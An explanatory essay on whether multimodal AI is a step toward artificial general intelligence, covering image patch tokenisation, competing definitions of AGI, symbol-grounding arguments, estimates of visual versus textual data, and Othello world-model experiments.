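# Multimodal AI as a step toward artificial general intelligence, and the hurdles that are not technical

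## What the question asks, and how it arose

Multimodal artificial intelligence is AI that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound, video or the movements of a robot's arm. Researchers call each kind a modality. A program that answers a typed question about a photograph, for example, is multimodal. The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is looser, and refers to AI with roughly the range and level of human cognitive ability. Since 2021 researchers, companies and journalists have repeatedly called multimodal systems a step, or a "stepping stone", toward AGI.

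Whether they are right depends partly on facts, which experiments can help establish, and partly on what "general" and "stepping stone" mean. The claim also raises the question of what would still stand in the way if engineers could build AGI, and no experiment on a model can answer that.

### From a photograph to the numbers in a language model

Before a language model processes a sentence, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers whose values it learned in training. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, then updates each vector using the others, layer after layer, and predicts the next token from the result. This procedure doesn't depend on the vectors having come from words. To make the model handle a picture, an engineer has to turn the picture into a sequence of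 vectors of the right length, but can leave most of the rest of the model unchanged.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, worked out a simple way to do this. Take a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, feed to their models. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue. Treating every pixel as a token would make a sequence of 50,176 tokens, and since a transformer compares every token with every other, each layer would need about 2.5 billion comparisons. The software therefore cuts the picture into square patches. With patches 14 pixels on a side, their number is

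N = HW / P² = (224 × 224) / 14² = 256,

where H and W are the height and width of the picture and P is the side of a patch. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. The software writes these out in a single row, and the model multiplies the row by a table of learned weights with 588 rows and D columns, where D is the length of its text vectors. The product is a vector of length D, the same shape as the vector for a word.

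Dosovitskiy and colleagues' model then adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence. At the start of training, these vectors carry no information about the picture's two dimensions. Each row has sixteen patches, so patch 17 lies directly beneath patch 1, but the network has to learn this from examples, which is a handicap when there is little data. After training on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled images, the transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, an older design with built-in assumptions about images. It matched or beat them after training on 14 million to 300 million images. A design made for text could therefore also learn pictures, given enough of them, which made the idea of one network for everything much more plausible.

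In late fusion, developers connect a language model already trained on text to a separately trained image encoder, which processes the image patches and passes its output to the language model. In native multimodal training, they train one model from scratch on text and images together. (Shukor and colleagues use "late fusion" more broadly, for any network in which text and images meet only in the deeper layers, so some of their late-fusion models are native too.) Joining trained parts is common and needs comparatively few examples, but Shukor and colleagues raise the worry that separate training leaves biases that keep a model from exploiting the connections between text and image.

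This engineering choice matters to the argument about AGI because a late-fusion system acquired most of its abilities from text before it was trained on images. Its successes are therefore poor evidence that images made it more capable.

### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on performance at jobs and doesn't specify any mental ability. Perception matters only where paid work requires it, and a system could fail at a large minority of tasks and still qualify. It is unclear whether the definition includes manual work such as cooking and plumbing, for which a system would need something like hands. OpenAI has also used other wording. *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and Altman (2026), in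 *Our principles*, keeps AGI in the company's mission without defining it. The meaning has also drifted outside OpenAI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes a term that once belonged to technical papers and whose meaning "has slipped".

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility is the range of abilities, and proficiency is the level reached in each. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. It turns the list into a score with ten equally weighted parts, two of which are visual and auditory processing. The score deliberately excludes motor skill and touch, because it is meant to measure the mind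 and not the quality of its sensors or limbs. It also excludes specialised know-how with economic value, and the paper warns that the score does not directly predict automation. A system could therefore meet this definition without meeting OpenAI's.

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* that a complete definition of AGI must include problems that originate in physical reality, such as repairing a car, untying a knot and preparing food. He holds that many such problems cannot be restated as the manipulation of symbols.

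A system might pass every written examination, follow any film and conversation, and remember what it learned last month, yet be unable to untie a shoelace. Hendrycks and colleagues could call it AGI, but Spiegel could not. Under OpenAI's Charter, the answer would depend on how much paid work the system could take over. The choice of definition already affects how people judge real products. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick counts only intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, and on that basis judges one of Anthropic's 2026 models to be "almost" AGI.

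### Three readings of "stepping stone"

Someone who calls multimodal AI a stepping stone may mean that perception is a necessary part of AGI. Whether this "component reading" is true depends mostly on how AGI is defined. It is true under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, since a system without sight or hearing cannot get full marks. For Spiegel, perception is necessary but far from sufficient, because the system must also act. Under OpenAI's definition, the answer depends on how much valuable work a system could do from text alone. The component reading is also a modest claim, because even if it is true, nobody could tell from finished work on perception when AGI will arrive.

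A different claim, the training reading, is that learning from several modalities makes a system more capable in general, including at tasks without images. Researchers can test this by training two models that differ only in whether they also learn from images, then comparing them on text-only problems. A gain from the images is called cross-modal transfer, and a loss is called interference. This test hardly depends on how AGI is defined, but it does require controlled training, because comparing finished products built on different data would not isolate the effect of the images.

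On the forecast reading, multimodal success is a sign that AGI is near. That follows only if the remaining gaps are few or the same methods will close them. A person can accept the component and training readings and still reject the forecast, because perception may be necessary for AGI and useful in training even if durable memory or physical skill remains out of reach for decades.

### The claim since 2021

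OpenAI presented two models in January 2021, DALL·E and CLIP. DALL·E was a 12-billion-parameter version of the company's text model, GPT-3, that produced pictures from written descriptions. According to *Tell Me a Picture*, an item in the newsletter The Batch, DALL·E handled a caption and its image as tokens in one sequence and predicted each token from those before it, so it generated an image in the same way as it would continue a text. CLIP could rank pictures by how well they fitted a caption, but it did not produce them. It had a text encoder and a separate image encoder, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs. In its announcement, *DALL·E*, OpenAI claimed that the model could create plausible images for a great variety of sentences, and said that it planned to study the effects on professions, bias in the outputs and longer-term ethical challenges.

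Commentators made grander claims. Freethink ran an article titled *New AI can draw pictures, inching closer to humanlike smarts*. In May, Sahar Mor argued in *DALL-E: A Stepping Stone to Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) that narrow systems would not reach human-like performance across different fields, and that combining text and vision offered a way forward. Mor was then running a start-up whose product used GPT-3, so he had a stake in OpenAI's progress. He quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that text is an incomplete source "because we live in a visual world" and that processing text and images together "should make models smarter". The first remark supports the component reading, and the second is the training reading, stated as an expectation. Mor also reported failures. DALL·E generated 512 images for each prompt and relied on CLIP to pick out the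 best, and when the prompt was a peach-shaped bench, one result was a bench with the word "peach" on it. CLIP might label an apple as an orange if somebody had written "Orange" on it.

In the same year, the claim appeared in the title of a research paper, *Towards artificial general intelligence via a multimodal foundation model* (Fei, Lu and colleagues, 2021). The paper described BriVL, a model that a team based largely at Renmin University of China had trained on some 650 million pairs of images and Chinese text from the web. The text was only loosely related to the images, so a photograph of friends enjoying themselves might carry only the words "What a nice day!". BriVL had one encoder for text and one for images, and each turned its input into a vector. Training moved the vectors of true pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The researchers then applied the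 model to several tasks, including sorting news articles, classifying scenes in remote-sensing images and answering questions about pictures.

Fei and colleagues also claimed that BriVL had "strong imagination ability". To show this, they took an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels until BriVL's vector for the image matched its vector for a word. For "science", this produced a face with glasses and a conical flask. To get clearer pictures, they used a separate image generator, VQGAN, and guided it by how well BriVL matched its images to the text. They concluded that pre-training of this kind "can make a giant stride towards AGI".

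The experiments support a smaller claim. BriVL was trained to match texts with images, and the associations it learned were useful on several tasks, which is a gain in breadth. The pictures show which visual features its encoders associated with a word; the researchers call this "imagination". They supported the component reading with a separate argument from neuroscience, that some neurons in the human brain respond to the same object whether a person sees its picture, reads its name or hears it. That argument makes multimodal learning reasonable to try, but it doesn't show how far away artificial general intelligence still is.

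DeepMind's Gato, which used one network for conversation, games and a robot arm, followed in 2022. In March 2023 a Microsoft team published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and suggested that one could view the model as an early, still incomplete AGI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites the paper among assertions that AGI is months or weeks away, although "sparks" is a weaker claim. The version the Microsoft team tested was purely a language model, so the best-known claim of progress toward AGI in those years rested on text. This counts somewhat against the idea that additional modalities were the decisive step.

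Google has since applied the phrase to world models, systems that predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), of Google DeepMind, called them "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" when they announced Genie 3, which generates a navigable environment from a text prompt. Google used almost the same words for Genie 4 in 2026, explaining that AI agents can train and be tested in such environments, which is close to the training reading. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* replied sceptically, but largely to the forecast reading, so both sides could be right. Its writer had lost count of the demonstrations that supposedly showed AGI to be close, and pointed out that a model can simulate a ball rolling downhill convincingly without knowing any physics.

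Image input has meanwhile become common. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and image input for all the company's current models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same inputs for that company's most capable model. Both list text as the output. Neither lists sound, video or movement, so "multimodal" covers only a small part of what it could for these flagship systems.

### What would remain if AGI could be built

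Some of the hurdles would remain however much the models improved, and OpenAI has named several of them itself. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company hoped for a global conversation about how to govern such systems and share access and benefits fairly. Altman wrote in 2026 that democratic processes should settle key decisions about AI, that governments may need to consider new economic models, and that society needs time to absorb each level of capability. Euronews (2026) compared this with OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which described building AGI safely and beneficially, and noted the new emphasis on what society has to do. OpenAI still accepts a duty to make its systems safe, but because it sells them, it also has an interest in describing the work of adjustment as shared.

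The hurdles differ in kind. An ethical objection can be a reason not to build AGI even if it would work exactly as its makers intend. Societal readiness is the ability of workers, institutions and the public to adapt to a technology and to respond when it fails. Without it, a system that works well can still do damage. The legal problems are more practical, such as who is liable for a machine with no single purpose, and whether legislators can write rules for it before it is widely used.

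Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the premise that AGI will arrive at a particular moment and that these problems will begin then. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) reports their argument that treating AGI as a milestone is "seductive but misguided", because it marks no clear threshold and because the important effects of AI will come from its long-term spread through society. If they are right, employers, schools and courts will face the hurdles with each new use of AI, starting with systems that nobody calls AGI.

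## Arguments over whether general intelligence needs more than text

Two arguments support the view that perception is a necessary part of AGI. The first is about meaning. Words stand for things, and a system trained only on text may have no way to connect its words to those things, a connection researchers call grounding. The second is about data. People write down only part of what they see and do, so a system that learns from text alone may lack knowledge that general intelligence requires. A system might have only one of these problems, since it could answer every question correctly without grounding, or have grounding and still know too little.

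### A dictionary with no way out

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean something to the computer itself, and not only to the people reading its output. He called this the symbol grounding problem, and motivated it with a thought experiment that *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) calls the Chinese Dictionary. Suppose you had to learn Chinese, as your first language, from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every character you looked up would lead only to other characters. Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round, as *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) recounts.

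His argument has two premises. The first, which *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) restates, is that symbols cannot all get their meaning from other symbols. The words in a book, for example, mean something only to a reader. The second premise is that the senses supply the missing meaning. This is easier to doubt, because someone could accept the first premise and still think that meaning might come another way, such as through conversation with people who have seen the things the words refer to.

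*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes how Harnad thought the senses give words meaning. They first produce an analogue copy of the input, an "iconic" representation, which lets the system tell one input from another. The system then reduces such copies to the features that mark out a category, such as horses. This "categorical" representation is still sensory, but the system can attach a name to it. Once it has a basic stock of names, it can combine them to build the rest of its vocabulary. In Harnad's example, someone who has learned by looking what horses and stripes are can learn the word "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and will recognise the first zebra they see.

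Even if Harnad is right, perception is necessary only for a base vocabulary. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through words. A person who has never visited Antarctica can know a great deal about it indirectly. On this account, a language model trained only on text would have indirect grounding without the direct grounding on which indirect grounding depends.

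Researchers disagree about whether the argument applies to language models. Harnad aimed it at symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate discrete symbols by explicit rules, and he hoped that combining such programs with neural networks would solve the problem. Language models are neural networks that turn words into vectors. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) holds that this makes no difference, since text is as ungrounded as any other string of symbols. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* instead calls the problem ill-posed because it inherits the assumption that minds are symbol systems.

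### The octopus, the radio and the frisbee

Thirty years after Harnad, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the argument to language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns. After a while it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It handles small talk well, but then the islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it cannot give useful advice.

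Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between the form of an utterance and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Their argument also depends on the premise that nobody can recover this relation from form alone, however much of it they have. If the premise is true, a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" (quoted in Chalmers 2024, *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*).

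The octopus example is weaker than the premise. The octopus fails partly because it has overheard only two people who never discussed bears, whereas a model trained on the web has processed camping guides, hunting stories and instructions for sharpening sticks, and may well give good advice. Bender and Koller could reply that the model still doesn't understand the advice, but then their argument would no longer imply an observable failure. OpenAI and Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by performance, so under their definitions a lack of understanding would count against a system only if it eventually made the system perform worse.

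In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) tie the argument more closely to performance. They rank what a learner has access to in five "World Scopes": a curated collection of texts, the internet, perception, embodiment (acting through a body) and social life. Courses in natural language processing often teach that nobody can learn a language from the radio, and Bisk and colleagues see the internet as a modern radio. Their premise is that communication relies on knowledge people don't bother to write down because they assume everyone can see it. Linguists call this reporting bias, and a bigger collection of text will tend to repeat the same omissions.

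The paper gives example questions for each level. A system that has watched enough video should be able to answer "Will this car fit through that tunnel?" It would find it harder to say whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make the better frisbee, because it has never thrown anything. Another question is whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A system that has learned only from text may know that oranges and baseballs both roll, but not how their textures compare or how far each gives when squeezed.

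Bisk and colleagues predicted that an ideal system with perception would cope better with rare situations than any text-only system. They also thought that training on text was reaching diminishing returns. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 175 billion parameters had gained only 8 percentage points over models about a tenth of its size or smaller, and still missed about a quarter of the items. The text-only GPT-4 studied in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* showed that this second judgement was premature. Training on text may still have a limit, but people had placed it too low.

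### What text can and cannot contain

The data argument needs no theory of meaning. Let W be the state of the world, T all the text available for training and M the trained model. If the model learns about the world only through the text, and nobody builds other knowledge into it, then

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; T),

where I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. More computation cannot recover a fact that left no trace in any text. If the developer adds images, V, the information available becomes

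I(W; T, V) = I(W; T) + I(W; V | T).

The last term is what the images would add for someone who had already read everything. It cannot be negative, so images never lower the limit, although a real model may fail to use them well. The formulas don't show how large the term is, or whether the limit for text lies below AGI. Text can also carry visual facts spread across many sentences. One shadow of a cup may hide its handle, but enough shadows from different angles reveal the whole shape. Similarly, a trillion sentences may together describe many things that no single sentence describes fully.

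Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for years the chief AI scientist at Facebook's parent company, has tried to put numbers on the gap. In the version that Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records, a large language model learns from 10^13 tokens, roughly all the good public text on the internet. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it. At two bytes per token, that is 2 × 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumes a million nerve fibres per eye, each carrying 10 bytes per second:

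16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes.

He concludes that the child has seen about 50 times as much data as the largest language models were trained on, and that text is too scarce and too narrow a channel for learning how the world works.

The result depends heavily on the rate per fibre, which nobody can measure directly in a child's eye. LeCun's later version, in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, puts both totals at about 10^14 bytes. The child's total is near that figure if each fibre carries 1 byte per second instead of 10. Some estimates put the traffic in the optic nerves lower still, at about 1 megabit per second.

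| Assumed rate from the eyes | Child's visual input by age four | Text | Child's input divided by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bytes per fibre per second | 1.15 × 10^15 bytes | 2 × 10^13 bytes | 58 |
| 1 byte per fibre per second | 1.15 × 10^14 bytes | 2 × 10^13 bytes | 6 |
| 1 byte per fibre per second | 1.15 × 10^14 bytes | 10^14 bytes | 1 |
| 1 megabit per second in total | 7.2 × 10^12 bytes | 10^14 bytes | 0.07 |

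Under different plausible assumptions, the child may therefore receive much more data than the model or much less. A better estimate of the nerve's capacity would narrow the range, but it wouldn't fix the more basic problem that bytes don't measure useful information. Suppose a camera films a blank wall for an hour at 25 frames per second, with each frame the size of the 224-by-224 photograph described earlier. Uncompressed, the film takes up 13.5 gigabytes, more than ten thousand times as much as a long novel, but a learner would get almost nothing from it after the first frame.

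LeCun answers that the redundancy of video is an advantage. In self-supervised learning, the method behind language models and many vision models, the software hides part of the data and trains the model to predict it from the rest, which works only if the parts are related. He is right that a learner needs some redundancy. A child who sees a hundred cups fall can learn that dropped cups fall. But the thousandth frame of the wall is redundant too, and a learner gets nothing new from it. Compressing the data first wouldn't solve the problem either, because random noise is almost impossible to compress and contains no pattern to learn. JEPA, the method LeCun proposes, predicts an abstract summary of a scene instead of every pixel, so that the model can ignore detail it could never guess. By his own account, then, a good learner should discard much of the data that the sum counts. He also has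 a financial interest in the dispute, since The Next Web reports that he is betting $1 billion on this approach.

Even so, people learn from much less language than models do. Frank (2023) estimates that a literate 20-year-old has taken in up to about 400 million words, and that a child who hears little language may have heard only 6 million by the age of five. LeCun's 10^13 tokens come to about 7.5 × 10^12 words, nearly 20,000 times the 20-year-old's total. Yet even the child with 6 million words can learn the rules of a new board game. Vision might explain the difference, but so might inborn structure in the brain, practice in acting on the world, help from other people or a better way of learning. A count of bytes cannot distinguish between these explanations.

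### People who have never seen

Children born blind are a test case for the data argument, because LeCun's calculation would give them almost no input. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* makes this point and asks that such comparisons include blind and deafblind people. The commenter adds that comparisons of sighted people with current models should also count the models' training images. People born blind can become lawyers or mathematicians, so human-level intelligence cannot require a huge volume of visual data.

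Blind people also know a lot about how things look. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny, in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), asked people blind from birth and sighted people to sort animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. The groups agreed substantially on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so this result is surprising if blind people simply memorise what others tell them. The researchers concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. In a later study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind participants were less likely than sighted participants to say that bananas are yellow, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups expected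 two bananas or two stop signs to match in colour more often than two cars.

These findings support the view that language and inference can replace much of what vision provides, but they don't show that text alone is enough. Unlike a pure language model, the participants could hear, touch and move, and they had learned language from other people in a shared physical world, which is roughly what Bisk and colleagues say a language learner needs.

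### Could something think without any senses?

The philosopher David Chalmers states the grounding argument in two premises: language models lack sensory capacities, and genuine thought requires them. It follows that language models lack genuine thought. Chalmers questions the first premise, because text input might count as a kind of sense, but he focuses on the second.

To test the grounding argument, Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker" that has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. It might begin with arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and going on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers argues that we can conceive of such a being, and that what we can conceive is possible unless we have a reason to reject the inference. One candidate reason is the theory that every concept consists partly of sensory experience, which is plausible for "red"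 but much less so for "two". He finds that theories tying thought to the environment, the body or action are also more plausible for some thoughts than for others, but the grounding argument needs a theory that is true of all thoughts.

Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker would have serious limits. It could not fully grasp redness, pain or dancing, and perhaps not space as we experience it. Most of its ideas about the physical world would concern structure: quantities, causes and laws. If it could also exchange text with others, then after enough sentences about Barack Obama it could think about Obama himself, because those sentences trace back to him through the people who wrote them. On this view, language is an indirect causal link to the world, and so the other way to connect Harnad's circle of symbols to it.

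The argument depends on inferring that something is possible because it is conceivable, and some philosophers doubt that inference. Even if the inference is valid, the conclusion is about what could exist, not what anyone could train. Chalmers thinks a human born with no working senses, including bodily ones, would very likely never develop the ability to think. This leaves open whether an artificial network would face the same difficulty.

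Chalmers argues that a text model and a multimodal model should do about equally well on tasks set in words if both are powerful enough and receive the same information. They could receive the same information because a computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers, which an engineer could write out as text and give to a language model. Any benefit from images would then come from the facts they contain rather than their visual form. He doesn't deny that vision might add something else, such as a fuller concept of red, but he doubts that this would help a system answer questions.

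Ilya Sutskever reached a similar position from engineering. In an interview that Eye on A.I. (2023) released as a podcast on 15 March 2023, he was more guarded than he had been in 2021. According to the edited transcript in HackerNoon's *An Interview with Ilya Sutskever, Co-Founder of OpenAI*, he said that multimodality is "not necessary, but it is most definitely useful". As an example, he said that the vectors inside language models place purple closer to blue than to red, even though it seems obvious that nobody could learn about colour from text. Later experiments on trained models have compared such patterns with those of vision models in much more detail.

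Sutskever explained the trade-off further in a conversation with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, which Alan Thompson published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He said that a person hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime and so depends on other sources, while a network can learn from trillions of words, and visual information slowly enters text. He called this an "exchange rate" between text and images. He also described text as a projection of the world, and said a model must partly reconstruct that world to predict the next word. The exchange rate applies only where text contains some trace of the fact in question. Perhaps no amount of text could convey how a particular orange feels in the hand.

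### The round table in Shanghai

The same disagreement came up at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. Lin Dahua, chief scientist of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, asked four other researchers whether future AI should centre on language or the world. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported their answers in *WAIC五位首席科学家交锋* (2026).

Qiu Xipeng, a professor at Fudan University, argued that intelligence still depends on language, and that images and other signals should be aligned with language rather than replace it. He thought that current models are far from understanding the world mainly because they lack context, the complicated circumstances in which real events take place, which more images alone would not supply. He later suggested developing coding models and software agents as far as possible and letting them design future multimodal models, which would make text-based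 ability the stepping stone.

Zhao Deli, chief scientist at the research institute DAMO Academy, called multimodal models the paradigm of the next generation of intelligence. He pointed out that cheetahs hunt and ants find their way without language, and that they learn through imitation, interaction and feedback. He also argued that the physical world requires a model of space, physical properties, cause and effect, and motion, while a language model handles a one-dimensional sequence. The animals show that impressive skills can exist without words, but they are weaker evidence about general intelligence, since a cheetah is a specialist. A one-dimensional sequence is also less restrictive than it sounds, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues' network received image patches as a sequence and learned their arrangement from data.

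Liu Ziwei, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, compared language to a fossil fuel that people have accumulated over a long time but that will run out. Like Sutskever, he called language a projection of the world, but he drew the opposite conclusion. Referring to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows, he said that one can learn a good deal from the shadows but has to leave the cave eventually. He was cautious about images and videos as a replacement for text, saying that most of those online are fairly static and that hardly anyone records long activities such as a day's housework. If so, existing video often lacks the same visual information that text does.

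Zhang Xiangyu, chief scientist of the AI company StepFun, thought that unless models can keep learning from experience, it makes no difference whether researchers start from language or vision. He compared a new intern, who is of little use at first but improves quickly on the job, with a coding assistant, which improves very little however long someone uses it. He attributed language's current success to the fact that people have collected and cleaned it and that it is dense with information, which suits models that learn by imitation from a fixed data set. Visual signals work badly under the same method because they are sparse and high-dimensional.

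The speakers agreed less than 智东西 suggests. The article concludes that they largely agreed that multimodality was moving from an auxiliary tool to core infrastructure. Zhao and Liu argued for something like that, but Qiu kept language at the centre and Zhang regarded another problem as more important. None of them presented an experiment that would decide between the positions.

### What argument alone can settle

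Definitions of AGI that include perception, such as those of Hendrycks and colleagues and of Spiegel, make multimodal ability a component of AGI without relying on a theory of meaning. Under OpenAI's Charter, whether it is a component depends on what paid work requires. Liu argued in Shanghai that many valuable tasks, such as those in manufacturing, require modalities other than text.

No argument has established the stronger claim that thinking of any kind requires senses. As Harnad argued, words cannot all get their meaning from other words, but a text-only system may be able to rely on words that people have already connected to the world. The limit on information is firmer, because such a system cannot know what no text reveals, even indirectly. It would need another source to learn those things. How many of them matter for general ability is an empirical question.

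A system may also need sight to do a job even if it could become intelligent without it. An engineer blind from birth can reason about a bridge as well as a sighted colleague, but still needs a person or device to report a crack that appeared this morning. This need for current information supports the component reading under any definition of general intelligence that includes such work, but it doesn't support the training reading, because the engineer learned to reason about bridges without seeing one.

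## Arguments over whether adding modalities is enough

Even if perception is part of general intelligence, developers may not be able to reach AGI by adding vision, hearing and movement to today's models. Benjamin Spiegel argued in The Gradient in June 2025 that this strategy "is sure to fail in the near term". He attributes the strategy to a shortage of data. Making models bigger worked for text and images because the web already held huge amounts of both, but nobody has a comparable amount of data on physical action. Companies therefore hope to build a general system by combining models of language, vision and action. Spiegel offers four premises against this approach, and native multimodal training weakens some of them much more than others.

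### Problems that resist symbols

Spiegel argues that many physical problems are hard to restate in symbols, and he contrasts them with the board game Othello. Two people can play a whole game with pen and paper because the discs only stand for positions on a grid, but they cannot sweep a floor or drive a car that way.

If "symbol" means any discrete code, the premise is wrong, since the computer inside a robot vacuum cleaner handles only strings of bits. The premise is much more plausible if symbols are words. In *Visual General Intelligence*, a white paper by Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues (2026), the computer scientists Shangzhe Wu and Jiajun Wu give examples of what people don't put into words, such as how a particular stroller folds or how dough responds to a rolling pin. But a system that receives camera images and sends out motor commands isn't limited to words. The premise therefore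 counts against a text-only route to AGI and much less against a multimodal one, whether or not the training is native. The shortage of data still supports Spiegel's position, because records of the forces in people's hands as they knead dough are much rarer than videos of them doing it.

### What a list of Othello moves can teach

Another premise concerns whether a network that predicts tokens learns a model of the world that produced them, or only many rules of thumb that happen to work on the training data. Researchers have argued about this largely using Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each new disc flips any opposing discs it traps in a line.

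In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on lists of Othello moves, with each token naming the square where a player had put a disc. The network received no board, no rules and no record of which discs were flipped, yet it learned to continue games with legal moves. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, which learned to work out the contents of each square from the numbers inside the network. This showed that the information was present but not that the network used it, so they also edited those numbers to match a different board, and the predicted moves changed accordingly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes these edits as confirmation that the network's record of the board helps cause its choice of moves.

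Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe, which left open whether the probe itself was doing part of the work. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found a simpler code. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Let r be +1 for that player's own disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour of the disc, +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

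c = r × t.

A linear probe can only add up weighted numbers, so it can read r directly but cannot compute this product from r and t. Nanda and colleagues also steered the network's moves by adding and subtracting vectors. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. It reports up to 99 percent accuracy in recovering the board without supervision, and very similar board features in all the models.

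Spiegel replies that a list of Othello moves is enough to deduce the whole board, but that we have no reason to think descriptions in language are enough to deduce the physical world. He also cites a blog post's claim that the network had learned rules that don't always hold. Under one rule, B4 is empty if it does not appear before A4 in the list, which is false once somebody plays B4 after A4. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) adds that the recovered board applies only to Othello and leaves out the mechanism that generates the moves.

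These findings could all be true together. A network might build a mostly accurate representation of the board from shortcuts that fail in unusual games. Probes would detect that representation, but the network would still make errors where the training data were thin. The experiments refute the strong claim that predicting tokens can never produce a record of the situation the tokens describe, but they are weak evidence about how complete such a record would be for a kitchen or a busy road.

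Spiegel also conjectures that language models reduce meaning to a kind of grammar. A system that had never perceived anything could reject "The fridge is in the apple" by learning a special rule that apples go in fridges and not the reverse, and with enough text it could learn such a rule for every acceptable combination. He expects training to find whatever is easiest to learn. But 10,000 kinds of object make about 100 million ordered pairs, so storing a rough size for each object and comparing sizes would take far less memory than storing a rule for each pair. By his own principle, then, training should sometimes produce part of a world model.

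Native multimodal training helps less here than one might expect because image models also take shortcuts, even though pictures show relative sizes directly. Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind, who also contributed to Kataoka and colleagues' white paper, gives the example of classifiers that label a picture "cow" because it contains grass.

### Scattered meaning and borrowed concepts

Native training most weakens the premise about systems that join a separate module for each modality in a shared space of vectors. Spiegel objects to how early systems such as BriVL matched photographs with captions, because one photograph can have many correct captions. If "an animal" and "our last day at the lake" both describe the same photograph, training draws their vectors together although they mean different things. Newer systems avoid such strict matching, but he thinks they still leave much of the meaning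 to decoders, the modules that turn the shared vectors back into words, pictures or movements. Because each decoder has its own training objective, each may render the same concept differently.

Native training largely avoids this problem if the network produces text and images as tokens in one sequence, as DALL·E did, because one objective then covers both. Spiegel recommends something similar, with one perception system for images, text and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving about. So he objects to late fusion more than to multimodality, but his objection still applies to most of the field. Deva Ramanan of Carnegie Mellon University writes in Kataoka and colleagues' white paper that most multimodal models are single-modal models with adaptors added later, and he regards training on raw streams from several senses as underexplored.

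Even a native model would keep some separation between modalities. Spiegel thinks that vision-language models struggle to count the letters in a word partly because they cannot see what they are writing, and a native model that receives words as tokens has the same limitation. It is also unclear whether separate parts are a defect. Yuki Asano of the University of Technology Nuremberg, who also contributed to the white paper, expects an artificial visual brain to need several systems with distinct roles, and notes that the human brain isn't homogeneous either.

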